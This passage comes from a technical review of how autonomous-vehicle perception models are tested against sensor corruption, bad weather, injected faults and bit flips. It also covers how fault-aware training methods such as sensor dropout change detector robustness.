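The labels can also be wrong, because an image generator that redraws a frame can shift or bend the lane slightly. CLIP checks whether an image matches its description, not whether the lane has moved. A model that correctly finds the new lane position is then scored as if it had made an error, so some of the measured loss may come from these shifts. Chance also probably exaggerates the worst result somewhat, because it is the worst of so many scenarios.

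The study still gives some evidence that a score on normal data can hide worse performance on degraded data, since R² fell in all three families. But the model also missed the researchers' target on normal data, reaching an R² of 0.85 instead of 0.94.

Other lane models have lost accuracy. Pasandideh and Rettberg cite LanEvil, a simulated benchmark of shadows, reflections, tyre marks and similar visual features that can mislead lane detectors. On average, these features lowered the detectors' accuracy by 5.37% and their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, by 10.70%. Shadows had the largest effect.

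### Which corruptions hurt most

Larger benchmarks test models built for full-size vehicles. One, nuScenes-C, applies 27 kinds of corruption to nuScenes recordings. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that Dong and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, corrupted only the validation data. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, and CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR. The table shows mAP averaged over five severities and, in brackets, the share of clean mAP retained. A dash means that there is no result for that sensor.

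| Corruption | BEVFormer, cameras | CenterPoint, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 |
| Snow | 5.7 (14%) | 55.9 (94%) |
| Rain | 25.0 (60%) | 56.1 (95%) |
| Fog | 32.8 (79%) | 43.8 (74%) |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 (100%) | 54.2 (91%) |
| Random (Gaussian) camera noise | 15.0 (36%) | – |
| Motion blur | 19.8 (48%) | – |
| Random (Gaussian) LiDAR noise | – | 45.8 (77%) |
| Lost field of view | – | 20.8 (35%) |
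| Faulty motion compensation | – | 11.0 (19%) |

Snow and image noise affect the camera model most, while snow barely affects the LiDAR model, CenterPoint. CenterPoint's two largest losses come from problems unrelated to weather, so testing it only in bad weather would miss them. One arises when software wrongly corrects for the vehicle's own movement, a correction that is needed because a spinning LiDAR measures different points at slightly different moments. Objects then appear distorted or in the wrong place, and CenterPoint loses four fifths of its mAP.

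The table can't show that snow is generally worse than fog for cameras. Song and colleagues point out that the severity levels are not calibrated in physical units such as snowfall or visibility, so level 3 snow may be much more or less extreme than level 3 fog. *MultiCorrupt* specifies fog by approximate visibility, at 300, 150 and 50 metres, and snow by approximate snowfall, at 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour, so a developer can compare its levels with weather records for a planned route.

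Song and colleagues' own detector, RoboDistill, retains 98% of its mAP in snow. But they had pretrained its image component on the benchmark's corruptions, so snow was not a held-out corruption.

Xie and colleagues created a second benchmark from the same recordings. It is also called nuScenes-C, so results from the two are easy to confuse. The benchmark contains 866,736 images, covering eight corruptions at three severities. Its harshest "camera crash" setting removes five of the six cameras. Xie and colleagues also found that the size of the visible change in an image poorly predicts the harm. Motion blur, for example, barely alters the overall distribution of pixel values but clearly lowers detection scores.

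The survey by Gong and colleagues uses this second benchmark and another called BEV-Robust. In BEV-Robust, noise reduces the mAP of the camera-only detector BEVDet from 29.2 to 3.3, and that of BEVDepth from 33.2 to 5.1. BEVFusion and TransFusion, which combine cameras and LiDAR, retain 93% and 98% of their scores under noise, and 88% and 86% in bad weather. The survey's table is more reliable than its text in one place, where the text states that BEVFormer retains over 96% of its score on the second nuScenes-C. The table gives 52% to 68%, depending on the corruption.

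Fusion models tolerate image noise well because they can rely on LiDAR, but they are more vulnerable when the LiDAR degrades. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the number of LiDAR beams from 32 to 16, 8 and 4, and five fusion detectors retained between 63% and 79% of their NDS. With some camera images missing, they retained between 84% and 98%. TransFusion had the largest gap, retaining 63% with fewer beams and 98% with missing camera images. It uses only the point cloud to make its initial estimates of where objects are, so cameras can't make up for objects that the LiDAR misses at that stage.

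Timing faults also lowered every detector's NDS, by between 21% and 26%. The researchers randomly froze 20%, 40% or 60% of the sensor frames, so that the cameras and the LiDAR no longer showed the same moment. A check on image quality would not reveal this fault, because each image or point cloud can look normal on its own.

### Do the best models lose least?

The five detectors in *MultiCorrupt* provide a small test of whether detectors that score high on clean data also lose little on corrupted data. The last four columns show the percentage of its clean NDS that each detector keeps, first averaged over all ten corruptions and then for three of them individually.

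| Detector | Clean NDS | All ten | Fewer beams | Fog | Missing cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 83.4 | 68.9 | 76.7 | 95.4 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 97.4 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 83.0 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 97.4 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 98.5 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 79.5 | 65.5 | 58.3 | 84.2 |

The models rank in the same order by clean score and by average share retained, except for the top two. SparseFusion has the best clean score, but CMT retains the most. CMT's developers trained it with one sensor's data randomly missing, so its advantage may come from its training as well as its design.

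The clean scores would not have predicted the size of the losses, though. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction have the same clean mAP, 68.72, but in fog BEVFusion retains 75% of its NDS and DeepInteraction only 58%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute DeepInteraction's weakness to the way it mixes camera and LiDAR features early, so that damage to one sensor's data affects both.

Camera models differ even more. In BEV-Robust, DETR3D and BEVDepth have similar mAPs on normal data, 34.7 and 33.2, but under noise DETR3D scores 16.3 and BEVDepth scores 5.1. BEVDepth first estimates the distance of each part of the image and uses those estimates to place objects, so noise can also cause errors through the estimates. DETR3D does not have this step. Xie and colleagues found that models without explicit depth estimation tended to be more robust.

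Their study of 33 models helps reconcile these results. Models with higher clean scores generally scored higher under corruption, but they did not necessarily keep a larger share of their clean score. This fits the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* plots the scores of segmentation models and object detectors by publication date. Scores on ordinary images rose over the years, but scores under the most harmful corruption improved more slowly, so the gap between them has not closed. Segmentation models built on transformers, a newer type of neural network, handled corruption significantly better than those built on older convolutional networks.

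### Whether the detection comes in time

A score averaged over images does not show whether a model detects an object early enough for the vehicle to stop. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built their 2026 study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, around this question. They ran five general-purpose object detectors on the approach to a stop sign, mostly in the driving simulator CARLA rather than on damaged recordings. The stopping distance in metres is

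$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph on dry asphalt, the researchers set it at 25.55 metres. The detectors passed if their average confidence that the sign was there reached 0.75 before that point and stayed above it.

The first set of tests combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. The lowest setting put the sun ten degrees below the horizon, so the low-sun result partly reflects darkness and does not contradict the finding that simulated sunlight had little effect on BEVFormer.

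Failures also occurred in clear weather. In one such scenario, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. Average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 14 metres away. The result was similar in a drive with a real car at 25 mph when a person stood in front of the sign. All five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so agreement between them didn't show that they were right.

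The test was lenient in rain because the researchers used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario at 30 mph. Their own formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt for a car with a reaction time of one second, so some detections that counted as timely would be too late on a wet road. The researchers also acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and produces unrealistically sharp images at high speed, and that they tested only one type of object. Their results show which conditions deserve closer testing, but the failure rates would not apply on a real road. Finding out whether a lower score on recordings leads to worse driving requires tests in which the model controls the vehicle.

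### Synthetic corruption and real weather

Most of the results so far depend on simulated damage. A fog filter for photographs can give a distant lorry the same haze as a nearby cyclist, while real fog hides the lorry first. A snow filter adds flakes to a street recorded in dry weather but doesn't cover the lane markings or change how people drive and walk.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' scores on synthetically corrupted images track their scores on real degraded ones. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from German and neighbouring cities in ordinary weather. They ran each model on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on ACDC, a dataset of real street images recorded at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated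 the correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

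A model's average score over all corruptions predicts fairly well how it will rank in real bad weather, and its score on synthetic snow is a good predictor of its performance in real snow. Synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog poorly. Oddly, the frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicts it better. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker.

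These correlations are uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. If each counts as an independent model, a standard calculation (not in the paper) gives a 95% range of about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The difference between fog and snow is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but synthetic fog might be anything from useless to moderately helpful. The true ranges are probably wider, since many models share components.

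Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. They also write that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions. The correlations don't support that for a safety claim, because a correlation ignores the level of the scores. If three models score 60, 65 and 70 in synthetic fog and 20, 25 and 30 in real fog, the correlation is 1, but every model scores 40 points lower in real fog. The error could also go the other way, if the synthetic corruption is harsher than any weather the vehicle will meet.

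The choice of severity makes this problem worse. The researchers used only level 3 of 5, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Level 3 is sensible for separating good models from bad ones, but it hasn't been matched to a particular visibility or snowfall. Another severity would change the synthetic scores but might barely change the correlation.

The real recordings in ACDC show different streets from those in Cityscapes, so a model's lower score on ACDC may reflect unfamiliar places as well as bad weather. To isolate the effect of fog, a developer would need recordings of the same route with the same sensors in clear and foggy weather. With enough of these, the developer could also find the filter setting that causes the same drop in score as real fog of a known visibility, and use the filter to test many more scenes.

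## Fault injection into sensors, hardware and driving software

Benchmarks built from degraded recordings mostly imitate weather and image noise, and the models' outputs usually don't control a vehicle. Fault injection can test other kinds of faults and show how they affect driving. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault into sensor data, computer hardware or running software and observe the effect, often while the software drives a simulated car.

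### Five classes of fault

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by root cause into five classes. The table gives examples of each.

| Class | Camera | LiDAR or radar |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The colour filter fails, so colours come out wrong | A LiDAR's laser weakens with age and its range shrinks |
| Environmental | Low sun saturates the image | Wet asphalt absorbs LiDAR pulses, so the ground goes missing |
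| Calibration | Wrong lens settings leave straight lines curved | A radar sits at a slight angle and reports every object in the wrong direction |
| Software | Half of an image never arrives | A LiDAR's built-in filter discards valid points |
| Combined ("synergistic") | A camera has shifted on its mount and also faces fog | Heat warps a radar's housing while nearby surfaces create ghost objects |

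Possenti and colleagues created the combined faults by pairing entries from the other classes, so the list does not show which combinations occur on the road.

Calibration faults can be hard to notice because each sensor still appears healthy. A LiDAR turned by one degree produces a sharp, complete point cloud, but an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position. Combining the LiDAR data with camera images does not correct this error unless part of the system checks whether the two sensors are still aligned.

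Public datasets of difficult driving conditions cover weather far better than faults inside the sensors. Possenti and colleagues found that hardware, calibration, firmware and combined faults were largely underrepresented. A developer who adds such a dataset to the test set may still have almost no evidence about four of the five classes.

To help fill this gap, they released an open-source toolkit with 94 routines that alter recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Of these, 34 imitate environmental faults and 60 imitate faults from the other classes. Most come in mild, moderate, severe and extreme versions. The toolkit applies a fault to consecutive frames and labels each frame with the fault and its severity. One routine delays images by up to 0.8 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 11 metres.

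Some severities follow a physical formula. In fog, the LiDAR routine multiplies the strength of a return from distance r by

$$e^{-2\sigma r},\qquad \sigma=\frac{3.912}{V}$$

where V is the visibility. It deletes all returns from beyond V, and at half that distance only 2% of the original strength remains. But Possenti and colleagues use the formula only to grade severity, not to predict a real LiDAR's range, and they set most other levels by judgement. They describe results from the toolkit as "sensitivity evidence" and not as quantitative safety figures. Their own examples show single altered frames, and they leave the testing of perception models to later work.

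### Sensor faults in a complete driving system

Possenti and colleagues cite earlier work that injected faults into simulated driving systems. AVFI (2018) corrupts sensor inputs, neural networks and other components. DriveFI (2019) searches for the faults that most endanger safety. A 2025 method by Matos, Durães and Cunha cuts off the output of LiDAR and positioning sensors or adds noise to it.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system that combines cameras and LiDAR still drives safely when a sensor is faulty. Its method, FADE, models 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults. The researchers applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which is in commercial use.

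For each fault, the researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios in a simulator, with vehicles and pedestrians whose routes overlapped the car's. Apollo first drove each scenario without the fault. If it committed no violation, the researchers injected several random versions of the fault, such as rain streaks of different lengths and angles, and ran the scenario again. A genetic algorithm selected the versions that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its original path. It then recombined and altered them, repeating the process until the best four had not changed for three generations.

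The car committed a violation if it collided with something, obstructed another road user, sped, ran a red light, or failed to reach the destination it had reached without the fault. The researchers considered a fault capable of causing violations in a scenario only if more than five versions of it did so.

The researchers need the fault-free run to attribute a violation to the fault. Driving software also makes mistakes with working sensors, and at a difficult junction it might hit a van with or without a smear on the lens. Without the comparison, the researchers would attribute all such mistakes to the fault, a weakness that Tian and colleagues identify in earlier camera tests. The software could still pass one fault-free run by luck, but that is a less likely explanation when more than five versions of the fault lead to violations. Each violation is also a direct counterexample to relying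 on normal data, because the same software had passed the same scenario with working sensors.

The table shows the average number of violations per 100 scenarios, over ten repetitions, for eight of the camera faults and all the LiDAR faults.

| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilted sensor | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Displaced sensor | 90.6 |
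| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Rain, snow or dirt on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Signals from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Tilted camera | 0.6 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

The averages for all 24 faults add up to about 835 violations per repetition. LiDAR faults caused 615 of them in 800 scenarios, and camera faults caused 220 in 1,600.

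Tilting the LiDAR severely impaired Apollo's driving, while tilting the camera had little effect. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses the point cloud directly to locate obstacles, whereas the camera mainly helps to classify them. The fusion detectors tested on recordings were similarly dependent on LiDAR. The camera mattered more at traffic lights. When a white balance shift gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. Strong light that affected both sensors made violations much more frequent.

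These numbers are not crash rates, because Tian and colleagues do not grade the violations by severity, and a car that detects a broken LiDAR and pulls over safely would still fail to reach its destination. The genetic algorithm also searched for damaging versions of each fault, so a typical raindrop or knock to the sensor may do less harm.

How researchers model a fault also affects the number of violations they find. Tian and colleagues ran the same search in the same scenarios with image corruptions from an existing benchmark. The benchmark's increase in brightness caused 9.6 violations, against 28.1 for their own overexposure model. They take this as a sign that FADE finds violations more effectively, but it also shows that two models of much the same problem can produce counts that differ by a factor of three. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for the broader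 LiDAR contamination fault alone, so the contamination model must have been considerably harsher.

The researchers then recreated five of the more damaging faults on a physical car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted the LiDAR, moved the LiDAR on its mount, or shone a powerful torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. For each fault, they selected ten simulated violations and tried to reproduce them, repeating this process five times.

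On average, 60% of the violations recurred with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with the tilted LiDAR, 80% with the displaced LiDAR and 92% with strong light. Most of these simulated failures also occurred with real sensors. But the researchers selected only cases that had failed in simulation, so the experiment does not show how often the real car would fail in scenarios that Apollo had passed in the simulator.

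### Lost frames and generated tests

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the driving software runs on the type of computer it would use in a vehicle, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and moves the virtual car. These tests can reproduce timing problems and computing errors of a car's computer that don't appear when the simulation runs on an ordinary workstation. Preparing them by hand takes about 12 hours for each type of fault, by one estimate.

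*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to do this work in about ten minutes. The model receives a program that describes a traffic scenario, together with a fault's type, timing and severity, and rewrites the program to include the fault's effects. Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model on 600 corrected examples and evaluated it on 200 other combinations of scenario and fault.

They tested two driving systems, a modular one with separate perception, planning and control, and PilotNet, an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. For the modular system, about 89% of the generated programs compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. For PilotNet, the figures were 85% and 53%. These results measure the quality of the tests and don't show whether either driving system is safe. Only the combination of fault and scenario had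 to be new, so a familiar fault could reappear in a different scenario.

The driving results come from a comparison with hand-built tests. The table shows the percentage of drives completed successfully when 1% or 10% of camera frames were lost.

| System and task | Hand-built, 1% lost | Hand-built, 10% lost | Generated, 1% lost | Generated, 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 92.4 |
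| Modular, tight turn | 100 | 88.8 | 99.6 | 86.2 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1 | 54.6 | 94.8 | 62.3 |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100 | 90.3 | 100 | 88.5 |
| PilotNet, tight turn | 98.4 | 84.6 | 99.2 | 82.6 |

The cameras recorded ten frames a second, so a 10% loss removes about one frame a second. That was enough to make the modular system fail in 45% of its overtaking drives in the hand-built tests, even though the remaining frames were intact. Yuan and Kurdahi do not list success rates with no lost frames, so some of the failures at 1% loss may have happened anyway.

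The generated tests correctly identify overtaking as the most sensitive task but are less reliable for measuring failure rates. With 1% of frames lost, the modular system failed to follow a vehicle in 2.1% of generated tests and 0.4% of hand-built ones. With 10% lost, the generated tests underestimated the overtaking failures.

### Injecting the perception error itself

Many different faults can lead to the same perception error. A dirty lens, a dead sensor and a poorly trained network can all cause the car to miss a pedestrian. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026; preprint 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues therefore inject errors directly into the list of objects that perception passes to the control software, without simulating the fault behind them. They delete or move vehicles, add false ones, hide a whole region or delay the information.

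In their simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the left. They ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. All runs had the same ordinary sensor uncertainty, and the car collided in roughly 1% of those without injected errors. A missed vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, a rotation of all perceived positions by 2.5, a false vehicle by 2.2 and a delay by 1.8. Errors in the vehicles' perceived distances had no clear effect on collisions.

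The effect of an error depended heavily on the layout. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a detectable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds did not measurably raise them. Deleting or inventing the third vehicle reduced the odds to a quarter of their normal value. The ranking of the errors could change if traffic came from the other side or the gap between vehicles were different.

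These odds also understate the danger of an error that is present. The researchers set the chance of an error at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. For "permanent" errors, they drew once at random at the start of each run, so on average only about 18% of those runs contained the error. Across all the permanent-error runs, the odds of a collision were 3.9 times the baseline. If the extra collisions all happened in the runs with the error, roughly one in five or six of those runs ended in a collision.

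The results for distance are harder to explain. The car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the group with permanent errors. But if only 18% of the runs in that group contained an error, even a closest distance of zero in every run with an error would lower the average by only 1.57 metres. Something else must have differed between the two groups. The collision results don't show the same problem, because runs with a 1% or 5% chance of an error did not have significantly different collision odds from the baseline.

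Injecting errors directly into the perception output shows how the rest of the vehicle responds to them, and a developer can use this method before choosing a sensor or training a network. It doesn't show which faults would produce those errors, so the perception model still needs to be tested.

### Flipped bits in the computer

Faults can also occur in the computer that runs the model. Radiation or leaking current can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. If that bit is part of one of the network's weights, the model uses the wrong value until it is corrected, even if the camera image is perfect.

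How much a flip matters depends on the bit. Computers often store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction f. Its value is normally

$$(-1)^s\times(1+f)\times2^{\,e-127}$$

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the first fraction bit changes the weight only to 0.75. Most weights are close to zero, so their first exponent bit is normally 0, and flipping it makes them enormous.

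Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, measured how single bit flips affected three object detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They injected 50,000 random flips into the weights and another 50,000 into the intermediate results that the networks calculate for each image. They counted a flip as a silent corruption if it changed the number of false or missed objects without producing an infinite or invalid value, which software could easily detect.

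Only 0.4% to 1.8% of bit flips in intermediate results and 1.5% to 4.2% of those in weights silently corrupted an image, but the damage was sometimes severe. When YOLOv3 ran on everyday photographs, it detected an average of 333 extra false objects per corrupted image after a flip in the intermediate results and 198 after one in the weights. Faster R-CNN produced hardly any false objects but lost between 10% and 33% of its correct detections on average. In some models, flips in the most sensitive bits removed about 90% of correct detections.

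Average precision measured this damage poorly. For Faster R-CNN on street images, bit flips in intermediate results changed average precision by less than 0.1 percentage points, although 0.7% of the images lost, on average, about a third of their correct detections. For YOLOv3, flips in the weights lowered average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they changed the detections in only about 3% of images. False objects reported with high confidence in those images lowered the score for the whole set.

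A flip that lasts for one image may do little harm if the car's tracking software ignores objects that appear only briefly. Qutub and colleagues therefore also tested bits permanently stuck at 1, using YOLOv3 and a street video of 126 frames. They counted a false object as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, or about half a second. After adjusting for the bits they skipped, they estimated that a random stuck bit in a weight had a 3% chance of causing a persistent false object. For the first exponent bit, the chance was 96%, and the false objects typically covered over 80% of the image.

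Yuan and Kurdahi's 2026 experiments flipped bits in the processors of a complete modular driving system while it was driving, and compared the effects of errors in perception, planning and control. Perception errors generally reduced the success rate least and control errors most, because control commands act directly on the vehicle. This ranking fits Qutub and colleagues' finding that most random flips do not affect the detections, but it does not rule out rare severe cases.

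Error-correcting memory can prevent much of the damage by storing extra check bits with each group of data bits, which let the hardware find and reverse a single flip. Qutub and colleagues noted in 2022 that designers typically protected only selected elements because of the cost. The failure rates they reported apply to flips that escape this protection, so a developer has to know which parts of the vehicle's computer have it. Developers can also train networks to tolerate flipped bits or missing sensors.

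### How often the fault occurs

Fault injection shows what happens once a fault is present, but not how often the fault occurs. The contribution of degraded driving to the total failure rate, q × r_d in the earlier formula, can be split by fault. If only one fault is present at a time,

$$q\,r_d=\sum_i q_i\,r_i$$

where q_i is the share of driving affected by fault i and r_i is the failure rate during that time. Injection tests provide evidence about r_i, and only for the severities and scenarios that the researchers chose. They provide none about q_i.

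Accounting for how often each fault occurs can reverse a ranking. In the Apollo tests, a tilted LiDAR caused about nine times as many violations as raindrops on the camera lens. But if the car drives with raindrops on its lens 100 times as often as with a tilted LiDAR, and the test counts reflect the relative danger on the road, raindrops would cause about 11 times as many violations in total.

Engineers can estimate statistically how often radiation flips bits. But they need repair and fleet records to estimate how often a LiDAR is knocked out of position or firmware freezes, and these rates may change with a new mounting bracket or software release.

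## Training with faults: methods and measured gains

Fault-aware training injects faults during training, when the model can still adapt to them. The main objection is that this prepares the model only for the faults it is shown. Researchers can check this by testing the model on faults left out of training.

### Blanking out a sensor

The simplest method is sensor dropout. For a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, one training step works like this:

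1. Take a recorded scene with its camera images, point cloud and labelled objects.
2. Decide at random whether to blank the cameras, delete the LiDAR points or leave both alone.
3. Run the detector on what remains and compute the usual loss against all the labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.

Because the labels stay the same, the detector must learn to find every object from the remaining data. Without dropout, a fusion model may rely so heavily on LiDAR that it never learns to detect objects with cameras alone.

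In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested this on nuScenes by removing the LiDAR from 25% of training examples and the cameras from another 25%. The table shows mAP for a standard BEVFusion detector, BEVFusion with plain dropout, the CMT detector with the same dropout proportions, and their own design, Grace-BEV.

| Detector | Clean | No LiDAR | No cameras | 4 of 32 LiDAR beams | LiDAR limited to 120° |
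|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 41.2 | 20.2 |
| BEVFusion, plain dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| CMT, dropout | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Grace-BEV, dropout | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 41.1 |

Plain dropout gave BEVFusion a slight ability to work without LiDAR but made it worse at everything else, including driving scenes with no fault. CMT's scores show that dropout doesn't have to reduce performance this much.

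Grace-BEV builds its bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, in two ways. One branch uses LiDAR to place image features on the map, and the other works from images alone. A small router weights the two branches, and another component adjusts the weight of image and LiDAR features at each point on the map.

The order of training mattered at least as much as this design. Zhang and colleagues first train the image-only branch, then freeze it and train the router and fusion component with dropout, and finally fine-tune everything together. When they trained the same network in a single stage, it scored 41.6 on clean data and 4.8 without LiDAR. The poor result for plain dropout may therefore be partly due to its training schedule. The full design adds 1.2 million parameters to BEVFusion's 40.8 million and increases processing time from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds per frame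 on a data-centre GPU.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector that keeps camera and LiDAR processing more separate. It has three decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into objects. One uses cameras, one uses LiDAR and one uses both. The researchers first train the decoders on complete data, then freeze them and train a router with dropout, using the right decoder for each case as the training label. MoME scored 71.2 mAP on clean data, 42.5 without LiDAR and 63.6 without cameras. It took 274 milliseconds per frame, compared with 270 for CMT, the model it is based on.

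Lower dropout rates can work too. *MambaFusion* (2026) uses a rate of 15%, and its detector keeps 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without LiDAR. The paper says this preserves "essential safety margins", but mAP doesn't measure a safety margin. A detector that keeps two thirds of its mAP may still miss a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

Developers can also blank a single camera instead of all six. *M²-Occ* (2026) describes an earlier method, M-BEV, that hides whole camera views during training and makes the network reconstruct the missing features from the other views. This can help with a lorry that extends into a neighbouring camera's view, but not with a cyclist who was only in the failed camera's view.

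### From missing sensors to damaged ones

For complete sensor loss, the objection is largely correct. When Zhang and colleagues left LiDAR loss out of the dropout stages, Grace-BEV's score without LiDAR fell from 32.8 to 5.2. When they left out camera loss instead, the score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8, well below that of the standard BEVFusion, which was trained without dropout.

Training with complete sensor losses did help with partial ones, though. Grace-BEV was never trained on LiDAR with a restricted view, yet it scored twice as high as BEVFusion when the LiDAR covered only 120°. In the same kind of test, MoME scored 50.6 and BEVFusion 22.0. The two faults are similar because a LiDAR with a restricted view is missing for part of the scene. MoME's router also uses only the area around each possible object, so it can choose the camera decoder for the part the LiDAR doesn't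 cover.

The benefit is smaller and less consistent when the sensor still delivers data, but of poor quality. With simulated mud on the camera images, MoME scored 65.6, while SparseFusion, which has almost the same clean score and no special protection against sensor loss, scored 67.2. On real night scenes from nuScenes, MoME scored 43.0 and BEVFusion 42.8. MoME did much better than BEVFusion in synthetic fog, 67.9 against 54.1, but its router can't explain the difference. The router had learned to recognise absent sensors rather than degraded data, and in fog it sent 99% of its queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, slightly more than in clear conditions.

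Grace-BEV beat its baselines in all 25 simulated weather settings, by 1.0 to 7.0 points. Some of that is a general improvement, since the version based on BEVFusion was already 1.4 points better on clean data, and its gains in darkness were about that size or smaller. The gain was larger in the heaviest fog, where mAP rose from 50.0 to 55.4. In the heaviest snow, both models failed almost completely, though mAP rose from 0.5 to 2.5.

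### Learning to repair faulty signals

A sensor that reads slightly too high is harder to recognise as faulty than a blanked one, because its signal looks plausible. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, designed a training method for such subtle faults. They tested it on signals such as steering angle, yaw rate and acceleration, so their results apply to camera and LiDAR models only by analogy.

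The method builds on masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input before it learns its actual task. In ordinary masking, the hidden values become zero. After the usual rescaling of the data, zero is also each signal's average, so the network learns to deal with a signal stuck at its average and with no other fault. Brandt and colleagues divide each batch of training data into three parts and damage each part differently:

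- They replace the chosen values with the signal's average, as in ordinary masking.
- They add a constant offset, drawn at random from a range of three standard deviations either way.
- They add random noise.

The network then reconstructs the original values, and the loss measures error only on the damaged ones. To detect an offset, the network has to learn how the signals normally fit together, such as how much sideways acceleration a given steering angle produces. The researchers then freeze this part of the network and train a small additional part to estimate the car's sideways speed.

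The data came from a 1963 Corvette in historic races. Each input covered one second of 11 signals, and the researchers damaged one signal at a time. Their network had the lowest error of the three they compared when a signal was offset. A network pretrained with ordinary masking was best when a signal was stuck at its average, but that pretraining made it worse at handling offsets on an unfamiliar track than a network with no pretraining. When no signal was damaged, the researchers' network was more accurate than the one without pretraining on the familiar track and equally accurate on the unfamiliar one. However, it took 600 passes through the data before the final 50, while the network without pretraining needed only 50.

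The new method also did well when the researchers doubled a signal, a fault they had kept out of training. This is a fairly easy held-out test, because many signals change little over one second, and doubling a nearly constant signal is almost the same as adding an offset. Brandt and colleagues chose offsets to stand in for scaling errors, drift and several other faults, and networks trained without offsets were less consistent under scaling errors too.

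A modified Lexus also drove itself using the network's estimate. When a wheel-speed signal was faulty, the car stayed on course with the pretrained network but left the virtual track with the network that had no pretraining. Driving was still unstable with the pretrained network when the forward-speed signal failed. The comparison network had never been trained on faults, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on pretraining and how much comes from any kind of training with faults.

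### Rebuilding the view from earlier frames

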